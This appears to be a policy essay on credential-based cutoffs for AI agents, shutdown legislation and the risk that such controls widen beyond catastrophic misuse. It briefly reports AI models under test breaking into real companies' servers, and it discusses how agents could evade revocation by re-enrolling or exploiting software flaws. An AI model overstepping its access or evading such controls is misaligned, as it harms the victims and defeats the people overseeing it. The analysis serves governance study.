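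According to an article in Just Security, a company claiming protection under the bill would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a listed risk. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it received. The writers, who helped develop the bill, think these rules make abuse highly unlikely.

That may be optimistic, because almost any company that stops a competitor from copying its product also gains commercially. If judges read "exclusive" literally, the law might protect hardly anyone from an antitrust claim over distillation. A looser reading could let companies defend commercial decisions by pointing to a real but secondary safety benefit.

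The bill's list is still more precise than the Forum's categories, and legislators can debate it in public before it takes effect.

### AI companies in GIFCT

Anthropic was one of seven companies that joined GIFCT in 2025, along with TikTok, Roblox and GitHub. By the end of the year, five members offered AI services. GIFCT requires applicants to let users appeal moderation decisions, publish regular transparency reports and publicly commit to human rights. The Forum describes no comparable conditions for joining its agreement.

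Joining GIFCT doesn't oblige a company to use the database. Hash matching also has limited value for a chatbot, which mostly writes new text. It could help with uploads, such as an attacker's manifesto, but the user might be a historian who wants a summary or an admirer who wants a sequel, so the request matters far more than the match.

### How an agent cutoff would work

To cut off an agent, services first need a way to recognise it. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, describes one in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Suppose a small company uses an agent to order laboratory supplies. Under Drake's design, the process would run roughly as follows:

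1. The agent has a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public. A registrar, which is a company accredited to enrol agents, checks that the agent controls the private key. A central registry then gives the agent a permanent identifier.
2. Before placing an order, the agent proves to its registrar that it still controls the key. The registrar issues a signed token that names the agent and the supplier. Drake suggests that tokens should last about five minutes.
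3. The supplier looks up the identifier to find out which registrar may vouch for this agent, and checks that registrar's signature on the token. It also checks that the agent has the private key, so that a thief can't use a stolen token alone.
4. The supplier applies its own rules and decides whether to accept the order.

The registrar can stop the agent by refusing its next request for a token. The last token then expires within five minutes, and the supplier doesn't have to receive a warning.

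Cutoffs take effect much faster when tokens have short lifetimes. The OpenID Foundation, a digital identity group, reports in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) that some companies store agent tokens that last four months. If services don't separately check whether a token has been cancelled, an agent could keep using it for about 120 days after its issuer decided to stop the agent.

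Several people or organisations could make the decision, and the agent's owner would have a different way round each one.

| Decision | Where the agent stops working | What its owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| One shop refuses the agent | At that shop | Go to another shop |
| A registrar stops issuing tokens | At every service that requires them | Move to another registrar |
| A model developer closes the owner's account | Everywhere, if the agent depends on that model | Switch to another model |
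| Many services follow a shared list of banned agents | At all those services | Appeal, if the list has an appeals process |
| A registry revokes the agent's identity | At every service that checks the registry | Enrol a new agent, if the rules allow it |

The shared list and the registry revocation are the clearest forms of an agent cutoff because services would stop making their own decisions. A registrar's refusal can have nearly the same effect if one registrar dominates the market or the others copy its decision.

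Drake rejects central revocation. Under the heading "No Administrative Identity Kill Switch", the draft gives nobody the authority to erase an agent's identity or revoke it by administrative decision. An agent in a dispute with its registrar can move to another one without the first registrar's consent, unless the agent's owner has previously chosen a lock that requires that consent. If the governing body removes a registrar's accreditation, the agents it served keep their identifiers and can choose a new registrar.

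This protects an agent's identity better than its ability to use that identity. If every registrar declined to serve an agent, it would keep its permanent identifier but have nobody to issue its tokens. Services can also refuse any agent they like. Because identifiers never change, somebody could easily publish a list of banned ones, and services could adopt it without asking the registry. Drake expects separate organisations to handle reputation and certification, so the design allows shared bans even though the registry wouldn't impose them.

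Such a list would work only if a banned agent couldn't simply enrol again. At the draft's two strongest levels of assurance, each identity requires a physical device, such as a security chip, that can't be reused for another identity, so starting again would cost some money. But the lowest level requires only software, so an owner could create a new identity almost for free. A service that wanted bans to last would have to distrust software-only agents in general, including those whose owners had done nothing wrong.

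The OpenID Foundation proposes another layer, in which services use signed records to decide which credential issuers to trust. Large organisations would probably set their own policies, while smaller ones would adopt somebody else's, much as small websites rely on other people's judgement when they use the GIFCT database. The foundation also proposes that systems refuse access when they can't verify an issuer. If a widely used authority stopped vouching for an issuer, all of that issuer's agents could lose access to many services at once, even if only one had caused the trouble.

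### What companies use and what is still a proposal

Some of the components already exist. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by the US standards agency NIST, names OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE as protocols that can identify agents inside a business and control what they may do. Companies can issue short-lived credentials that work only for a particular service. Many technology firms are also building agent registries and tools to manage agents' permissions.

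Services on the open web are less prepared. According to NIST, the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, is in the early stages of developing credentials that tie a consumer's agent to its user. Meanwhile, people often give agents their passwords, and a website may then be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The OpenID Foundation found that this also happens in regulated industries, where insurance companies have let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

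Under those conditions, a service can't stop the agent without locking out the person too. This is why the OpenID Foundation's main recommendation is to give agents their own credentials. NIST is running a project on how to identify agents and authorise their actions, but its blog post doesn't discuss a shared cutoff.

Drake's registry is a proposal by one individual, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The October 2026 version expires in April 2027 unless Drake replaces it. The body that would govern the registry doesn't exist yet. Drake lists an implementation at his own company, 1id.com, and two websites that accept its credentials. The design has therefore been implemented, but it is very far from something that all services honour.

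Neither Drake nor NIST proposes a cutoff reserved for catastrophic misuse. Drake's draft rules out a central power of revocation for any purpose, so it does not need to define which purposes would justify one. The Forum's capabilities of concern and the bill's list of risks come closer to defining those purposes, but neither is connected to an agent's credentials. The Forum's agreement lets companies warn one another, and the bill would protect some kinds of cooperation from antitrust law.

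Someone designing a narrow cutoff could combine these pieces by using a list of catastrophic risks as the inclusion criteria and short-lived tokens for enforcement. The designer would still have to decide who judges the evidence, how quickly, and whether the agent's owner can object before the agent stops working.

### Why anyone would want one

A single service often can't see enough to recognise a dangerous agent. Someone preparing an attack might have an agent research a method on one website, rent computers from a second company and order equipment from a third, and each request could look ordinary. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, companies behind the distillation campaigns already exploit this weakness by spreading their requests across providers to avoid detection at any one of them.

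Chains of agents make the problem worse. If a person's agent hires a second agent, which hires a third, the last service in the chain may know nothing about the person who started it. Even a service that recognises the danger can refuse only the request it receives, and the agent can try another service within seconds.

Meserole testified that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used advanced agents at every stage of cyberattacks, from reconnaissance to data theft. Less skilled criminals have also profited, for example by selling ransomware written with AI. With a shared cutoff, companies could block such people without each having to discover the misuse itself.

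Agents can also cause trouble without a malicious user. In several incidents in 2026, AI models under test entered real companies' systems. In one that Just Security mentions, an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Banning bad customers would not prevent incidents like these, because the developer was running the model.

The incidents support the general worry about agents more strongly than they support cutoffs based on credentials. A model that breaks in through a software flaw bypasses the credential check, so revoking its credential wouldn't keep it out. The developer could stop a test more directly by shutting down the model. Sharing a warning might still help other companies look for the same intrusion, and is closer to what the Forum already does.

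A cutoff would be most useful against an agent that needs honest businesses to cooperate. A payment company, a cloud provider or a laboratory that makes DNA to order can require a valid credential before doing what the agent asks. Someone running a downloaded model could avoid enrolling it, but would then have to find businesses that accept unidentified agents. If important services all refused such agents, enrolment would become compulsory in practice, even for harmless agents.

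### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known dispute over blocking an agent involved Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has a tool that can buy things on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a US court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from Amazon's site, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It reasoned that the user of an agent, rather than the company that made it, accesses the site (summarised in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice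 and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. That description made a dispute between two companies sound partly like a question of safety. Amazon may have had real security concerns, but it also had a commercial interest in how customers shop on its site.

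On 10 September the court left its decision in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. That decision settled only whether the temporary ban should stand. The underlying lawsuit was still ongoing in August, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026), so Amazon could still win with fuller evidence or another legal argument.

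Rijo's conclusion that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar" goes further than a preliminary ruling on hacking law can support. Lifting a ban on Perplexity doesn't by itself require Amazon to accept its agent. The practical difficulty is recognising an agent that shops at a customer's request, because it may look much like the customer.

Separate credentials would make that easier. Amazon could accept the customer and refuse the agent, even if nobody widened a shared cutoff beyond catastrophic misuse. The same credential that let a laboratory supplier stop a dangerous order would also let a shop turn away a competitor's assistant.

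## Would an agent cutoff built for catastrophic misuse widen?

The argument that an agent cutoff would widen has four premises:

1. Once the mechanism exists, adding another kind of misuse costs little.
2. "Catastrophic misuse" has no sharp edge.
3. People with other grievances can reach whoever runs the cutoff.
4. People who lose their agents can't see the criteria or contest them.

An agent cutoff would be more likely to widen if extending it took little money or effort, if its boundary was vague, or if outsiders pressed for it. If its criteria were hidden, the widening would also be function creep in Koops's sense, because the people affected couldn't start the debate the change needed.

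The argument can't show that widening is certain. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman point out in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003) that one step can make another more likely without making it highly likely, let alone inevitable.

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) explains how this happens. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, uses "slippery slope" for any case in which decision A, which a person might like, materially raises the chance that others will make decision B, which that person opposes. He argues that a society's ability to draw an acceptable line today does not guarantee an acceptable line tomorrow, because different people may draw it and may want it somewhere else. He describes several mechanisms, most of which are relevant to agent cutoffs.

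### Adding a category is cheap

In Volokh's invented example, a city considers putting video cameras on its street lamps, with the tapes wiped every day and no face recognition. 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want only this limited scheme, and 60% want face recognition and permanent archives as well. But 30% of the people who like cameras in principle think they cost too much.

| What voters want | Share of voters | Would vote for limited cameras | Would vote to add face recognition later |
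|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Limited cameras only | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Cameras with face recognition | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 56% | 60% |

If the full system were proposed at the start, it would fail with 42% of the vote. The limited scheme passes with 56%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears and face recognition passes with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but the people who wanted only limited cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

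Volokh calls this a *cost-lowering* slippery slope. An early policy can also lower the legal barriers to a later one. A list of registered gun owners, for example, might give police enough evidence to get a search warrant if the government later banned guns.

Newzbin2 fits this pattern, since BT's existing filter made the film studios' order cheap to carry out. But Sky built a new system for copyright orders, so low cost wasn't essential. It wasn't enough by itself either, since NCMEC could have added a political picture to its hash list at almost no cost, and there is no public evidence that it ever did. An essay published by the AI Now Institute treats function creep as the normal way algorithmic systems operate, because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. That describes the software fairly but understates the role of the people who decide what to put on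 a list.

For agents, adding a category may be easy even before anyone builds a cutoff for catastrophes. The OpenID Foundation wants companies to have "kill-switch mechanisms" that can revoke one agent's identity in real time without affecting its user's account. It also recommends revocation lists, so that services can reject an agent "the moment a policy violation is detected". Such a violation could be as minor as opening the wrong folder. The foundation also mentions a standard for sending security alerts between companies as events happen.

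Governments also want AI agents to have identities. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa said federal agencies did not yet have a unified system for identifying agents.

Companies will therefore probably fund most of the equipment for ordinary security. A cutoff for catastrophic misuse may be added later, as one narrow use of a system that companies already use for much smaller problems. In that case, the cutoff would need protection from the system's other uses from the first day.

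### Catastrophe has no sharp edge

The closest thing to a legal power of this kind is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would amend the Homeland Security Act to require certain companies to maintain the ability to shut down their AI systems. The bill concerns models rather than individual agents, but shutting down a model would stop every agent that depends on it.

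Descriptions of when the government could use this power vary a good deal. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes orders triggered when a model already in use "causes" such harm. An article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) reposted mentions "an unacceptable risk to public safety or national security", and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) refers to models that the government "deems too dangerous". "Can cause" is much broader than "causes", because it could describe almost any leading model.

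The bill is more precise than these summaries. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a risky model action that the developer didn't intend. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that other unintended conduct would count only if its harm passed a threshold. Even so, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it is still unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when they would be justified.

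Loose summaries matter because people tend to remember a law by its summary. Volokh gives the example of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Some people will conclude that the government may photograph people who are breaking traffic law, while others will conclude that it may record anything in a public place. Years later, somebody can cite the red-light cameras to justify the broader power. Similarly, people could come to remember a power to stop AI-assisted mass murder as a power to stop dangerous AI.

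A threshold measured in deaths or dollars is easy to apply after the harm has happened, but a cutoff is most useful beforehand, when somebody has to estimate a probability. Suppose the evidence suggests a 1% chance that an agent is helping with an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Stopping the agent may well be right, since the expected toll is 100 deaths, although 99 of every 100 agents stopped on such evidence would be innocent. Now suppose a hospital is almost certain that another agent is about to lock its computers for ransom, which might kill two patients. The hospital could reasonably ask why that danger doesn't justify a cutoff too.

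Volokh calls the resulting pressure an *equality* slippery slope. His example is a proposal to give parents vouchers for secular private schools. Some voters oppose all vouchers but think that if vouchers exist, excluding religious schools is unfair. In his invented figures, a proposal needs 55% of the vote to pass. Vouchers for all private schools would get only 50% at the start, but vouchers for secular schools get 60%, and extending them to religious schools then also gets 60%. Even a defensible line between the two proposals doesn't prevent the extension if enough voters dislike that line.

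*Administration cost* can also widen a rule. Rules that demand fine judgements are slow and tiring to apply, so people replace them with broader ones. GIFCT's incident protocol is easier to apply because staff don't need to establish a killer's motive before members start adding hashes.

The record better supports the premise that vague boundaries lead a list to widen than the premise that easy additions do. Adding an entry was easy for both NCMEC and GIFCT, but GIFCT's criteria widened much further, and its terrorist category lacked the clear legal core of the child-abuse category. Two cases can't settle the matter, especially as different kinds of organisation ran the lists.

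### Other people can reach the operator

Film studios took BT to court, European ministers threatened the platforms with legislation, and Europol asked the European Commission in a private meeting for child-abuse scanning to be used for other crimes. Such requests did not always succeed. Europol's has not led to a law, and GIFCT left out the broadest proposals when it revised its criteria in 2021.

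The organizations that run or fund an agent cutoff might press for new uses even if outsiders did not. If AI developers ran it, they would have commercial grievances, such as competitors copying their models, and any banks and shops that paid for it would tell the operator about fraud every day.

Volokh also describes a *political power* slippery slope, in which a first decision changes who has influence. Legal marijuana would create an industry with money to lobby for marijuana advertising, and a new government programme creates staff and beneficiaries who want it to grow. An agent registry would have its own staff, and companies would sell enrolment or compliance software. All of them could gain from new uses of the registry.

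*Political momentum* arises because legislators rarely know how much support a cause has and judge its strength by whether it has been winning. When the House passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, supporters said the gun lobby's hold on Congress had broken and began to hope for more gun control. The AI Kill Switch Act could have a similar effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted its powers passed before the next Congress begins. Passing them would suggest to other legislators that restricting AI is politically safe, whatever they thought of this bill. Frazier and Klaassen cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

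*Enforcement need* is probably the mechanism that fits agent cutoffs best. Volokh imagines a weakly enforced ban on marijuana. In his example, 20% of voters would rather keep the drug legal, but they dislike seeing people flout a law even more than they dislike the ban. A strict ban would fail if proposed first. After a weak ban has passed and people ignore it, those voters switch sides and the strict ban passes.

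The same sequence could follow if agent identities are easy to obtain. After the registry cuts off an agent, its owner could enrol another one ten minutes later. People who had doubted the registry might then support compulsory hardware, checks on owners' legal identities, or a rule that services must refuse unidentified agents. Each step would make adoption less voluntary, and its supporters could truthfully say they were only making the original rule work.

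The same need could lead the operator to collect more information. In a 2021 Jotwell review of Douek's essay on content cartels, James Grimmelmann warned that platforms might decide they need to know what users do elsewhere on the internet before judging their posts. A registry used to find an attacker who spreads requests across several companies would need that information from the start.

### Owners would see the cutoff but perhaps not the reason

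A person whose post matches a hash may never learn why it was removed. An agent's owner would quickly notice a cutoff because orders would stop arriving or a program would stop running, but might mistake the refused credential for a technical fault. The operator would also have a good reason to withhold the evidence, since telling someone planning an attack which purchase gave him away would help him try again. The premise about hidden criteria therefore only partly holds for agents, because owners would know that something had happened but not necessarily which rule they had broken.

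Hidden criteria make it easier for small changes to pass unopposed. In Volokh's *small-change tolerance* mechanism, people tend to let small changes pass because they have little time for policy. A ban on one rare type of rifle hardly seems worth arguing about, and anyone who does argue risks looking like an extremist. Volokh adds that journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series. If the steps are also secret, journalists may never cover them at all.

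A rule can also change opinions just by existing, which Volokh calls an *attitude-altering* slippery slope. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that police didn't need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, most people on both sides assumed that the telephone rule was right and argued about whether the internet was different. People who lack time to study a question can reasonably treat the law as evidence of the right answer. Volokh expects the effect to be stronger when a subject is complicated, when few people have firm views and when they trust the institutions involved. Agent credentials are complicated, and few people have firm views about them yet.

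People may also learn the wrong lesson from experience, which he calls *erroneous evaluation*. Suppose that, without any cutoff, an AI-assisted catastrophe would happen about once every 20 years. Even if the cutoff did nothing, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The cutoff's operator could still present those five years as a success and ask to use it for more purposes.

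### A registry with time to spare

The figures in this example are invented. A registry covers 10 million agents. Each year it handles 10 cases of possible catastrophic misuse and turns away 100,000 fraud complaints from banks and shops.

Because an attack could come at any time, two reviewers are always on duty, for a total of 17,520 working hours a year. If each of the year's ten catastrophic cases takes 100 hours, the staff spend 1,000 hours on them and are idle for the other 16,520, or 94% of the time. The registry costs $2 million a year, or $200,000 a case.

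A manager then notices that a fraud complaint takes ten minutes to check. The idle hours are enough to check about 99,000 complaints, nearly all of them, without hiring anybody. The cost per case falls to about $20. This would appeal strongly to the voters in Volokh's example who thought cameras were too expensive but wanted full value from them once the city had bought them.

If 0.1% of the registry's decisions wrongly cut off an innocent agent, 10 cases a year would lead to one mistake a century. Adding 99,000 cases a year would raise that to about 100 mistakes a year. The error rate may be higher for fraud, because a ten-minute check is likely to be less accurate than a 100-hour investigation. If it were 1%, the registry would make about 1,000 mistakes a year.

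The result would be different again if the registry used software to scan all 10 million agents for signs of catastrophic misuse. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 10,000 innocent agents in every scan, compared with 10 real cases a year. Like the error rate quoted for PhotoDNA, this percentage means little unless we know what it is a percentage of.

There is still a case for using the registry against fraud. If half the complaints are accurate, it could stop almost 50,000 dishonest agents while making 100 mistakes, and many people would accept that. But a registry that expected one mistake a century would have had no reason to set up an appeals desk. If one in ten of the owners it cut off appealed, whether honestly or not, and each appeal took an hour, the staff would need about 5,000 more hours. That would use up all their time, and a genuine emergency would have to wait behind disputed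 purchases.

Idle time is partly a design choice, because the registry could pay specialists at laboratories and security firms to be on call while they keep their regular jobs, as lifeboat crews do. It would then have no reviewers waiting for work, and anyone proposing a new use would have to justify a budget for it.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that people tend to write about the systems that widened. GIFCT's database, BT's filter and Russia's blocking register all took on new uses, but the IWF's address list and NCMEC's hash list have stayed limited to child abuse, as far as outsiders can tell, and Apple's scanner never launched. Grimmelmann notes that technology companies have long cooperated against spam and security threats, often with the police involved. If most of those arrangements kept to their purpose, the rate of widening could be much lower than the famous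 cases suggest. Nobody has counted them, though Volokh suggested studying cases in which a slippery slope seemed plausible but did not occur.

This objection makes it impossible to calculate the odds of widening, but documents still show the mechanisms at work in particular cases. Judges, for example, relied on existing filters when they weighed the cost of new blocks. Secrecy biases the evidence in the opposite direction, because outsiders can't tell a list that widened quietly from one that never changed. The two child-abuse lists are also useful because they have features a designer could copy. Single-purpose organisations compiled them, using definitions largely set by law, and their staff could look at the material.

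Some of the widening was right. Excluding the Christchurch video because the killer belonged to no group on a UN list would have been hard to defend. The reasons for companies to pool what they know about attackers also apply to fraud by agents. Those reasons support a new, open decision to include fraud, with an appeals process of the right size, but not adding it because the reviewers have no other work.

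Fear of widening can also defeat useful measures. Volokh describes a *slippery slope inefficiency*, in which most people would support a limited measure on its merits, but enough of them vote against it because they fear what it might lead to. A useful cutoff for biological attacks could fail because its supporters couldn't promise that it wouldn't be extended to other uses.

Another objection is that separate lists have stayed separate. Terrorist videos went into a new database, not NCMEC's, and no copyright site went onto the IWF's list, which is reassuring about list expansion. But those lists described different things, and nobody could tell from a video's listing who had posted it. An agent with a permanent identifier would have the same number on every list. Even if the lists were managed separately, a shop could check a list of dangerous agents, a list of suspected fraudsters and a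 competitor's blacklist in one lookup, and refuse any agent that appeared on any of them.

Finally, an agent's owner may be a paying customer who can object to a cutoff. Hash lists never had a constituency like that, whereas TechRepublic reports that the proposed shutdown power has already raised concerns about business continuity. Volokh acknowledges that his slippery-slope mechanisms can also work in reverse, and this may be an example, since every company that comes to depend on agents has a reason to oppose careless cutoffs.

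However, customers mostly defend their own accounts. A bank whose agent stops working can call a director at the registry to get it restored quickly, while a one-person business has to fill in a form. If large customers get exceptions, they have less reason to challenge the criteria, and the mistakes fall on people with less influence. Banks and shops are also paying customers, and many would ask for the cutoff to cover fraud.

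### Which kinds of widening look likely

The most likely change is pressure to make enrolment compulsory, because an owner could easily replace a banned agent. That change wouldn't require anyone to redefine a catastrophe. The next most likely is an extension to serious cybercrime and fraud, because the harm is real, the victims are organised, and the OpenID Foundation already recommends revocation for ordinary policy violations. If one shared system handled both catastrophes and everyday security, this extension would be more likely than not.

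Commercial uses are harder to predict. AI developers already cooperate against model copying for both safety and business reasons, but antitrust law limits how far they can cooperate. An open ban on competitors' shopping agents therefore seems less likely than a disputed case involving both motives.

Political uses look unlikely where legal criteria are narrow and courts are independent, and considerably more likely where a government controls the registry without those safeguards. Russia's register illustrates the risk when they are missing, but it is poor evidence about systems that have them.

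The evidence is good enough to say which pressures would exist and roughly which would be strongest, but not to give percentages or dates. No shared agent cutoff has operated long enough to study, and every comparison comes from a system that handled files or websites.

### Safeguards and their cost in an emergency

| Safeguard | Problem it reduces | Closest evidence | Cost in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
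| Closed criteria in law | Vague boundary | Child-abuse lists based on legal definitions mostly kept to their subject | A new danger may not fit |
| Separate credentials for separate harms | Cheap additions | PhotoDNA's licence limited its reuse until free alternatives appeared | Several credentials to cancel |
| Expiry dates | Cheap additions that nobody revisits | The EU's scanning exemption lapsed and returned with a limit on encrypted messages | A dangerous agent could return if nobody renews |
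| Public revocation logs | Hidden criteria and private pressure | Published judgments let people contest website blocks | An entry could warn an attacker's partners |
| Outside audit | Hidden criteria | A contractor examined the images behind NCMEC's list | Almost none, if it comes afterwards |
| Appeal | Hidden criteria | The IWF unblocked Wikipedia within days | Severe if it must come first |

Closed criteria would probably do the most to prevent widening, because a vague boundary seems to have mattered more in past cases than the ease of adding new uses. The law would have to forbid other uses explicitly, since a court may read silence as permission. In the Cartier case, Parliament had never passed a power to block websites over trade marks, but the judge found one in a general statute. Volokh prefers constitutional limits because a legislature can't easily remove them. A firm barrier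 against the broad measure also lets more people safely support the narrow one. An ordinary statute is weaker, but changing it at least requires a public vote in the legislature. A private consortium's criteria offer even less protection, since its board can rewrite them.

Separate credentials make it harder to extend a cutoff to new uses. In the camera example, Volokh suggests that the city could deliberately buy equipment that doesn't work with face recognition. Similarly, an agent could carry one credential for ordering DNA and another for shopping, with different issuers and no shared ID number. The OpenID Foundation recommends technical limits on where an issuer's credentials count. With such limits, a registry for laboratory orders couldn't stop an agent from buying groceries. The drawback is that a dangerous agent could keep renting computers after losing its laboratory credential.

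Charging for new uses would also help limit widening. The UK Supreme Court made rights-holders pay the cost of website blocks, which gave them a reason to request fewer. A registry could likewise charge banks the full cost of each fraud complaint, including appeals and reviewers' time, even when the reviewers have time to spare.

Expiry dates could apply to individual cutoffs as well as to the law. An emergency cutoff might end after 72 hours unless a judge confirmed it, which would limit its length without delaying its start. The EU's experience with its scanning exemption is only moderately encouraging, since a deadline can also rush a renewal.

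The evidence for public logs is the weakest. The OpenID Foundation wants systems to record who issued a credential, which agent received it, whom the agent was acting for and what it was allowed to do. Those records are meant for investigators. A public version could show each decision's date and category and the authority that made it, and delay publishing anything that might help an attacker. Even a count by category would show whether a registry built for catastrophic misuse had begun to handle fraud.

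A narrow cutoff is much easier to audit. An auditor could examine every case in full if there were ten a year, but would have to rely on a sample if there were 100,000. Volokh advises opponents of a broad measure to insist on a sound evaluation system while the narrow measure is still under debate and its supporters need their votes.

Appeals should come after an emergency cutoff, because an agent that sends one request a second would send 86,400 more during a one-day hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act would strongly encourage companies to obey first and argue later, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Tom's Hardware. Delay makes sense for some other revocations. The OpenID Foundation points to Secure Boot, which checks a computer's software as it starts and phases in its revocations to avoid outages. A phased cutoff would be useless against an agent in the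 middle of an attack, but sensible for a credential that thousands of harmless agents share.

A closed list of criteria works worst in an emergency that nobody foresaw when it was written. A law could allow a single cutoff outside the criteria if the cutoff ended automatically within days and could be renewed only by a vote. Without those limits, a justified exception could become a standing procedure, as it did at GIFCT after Christchurch.
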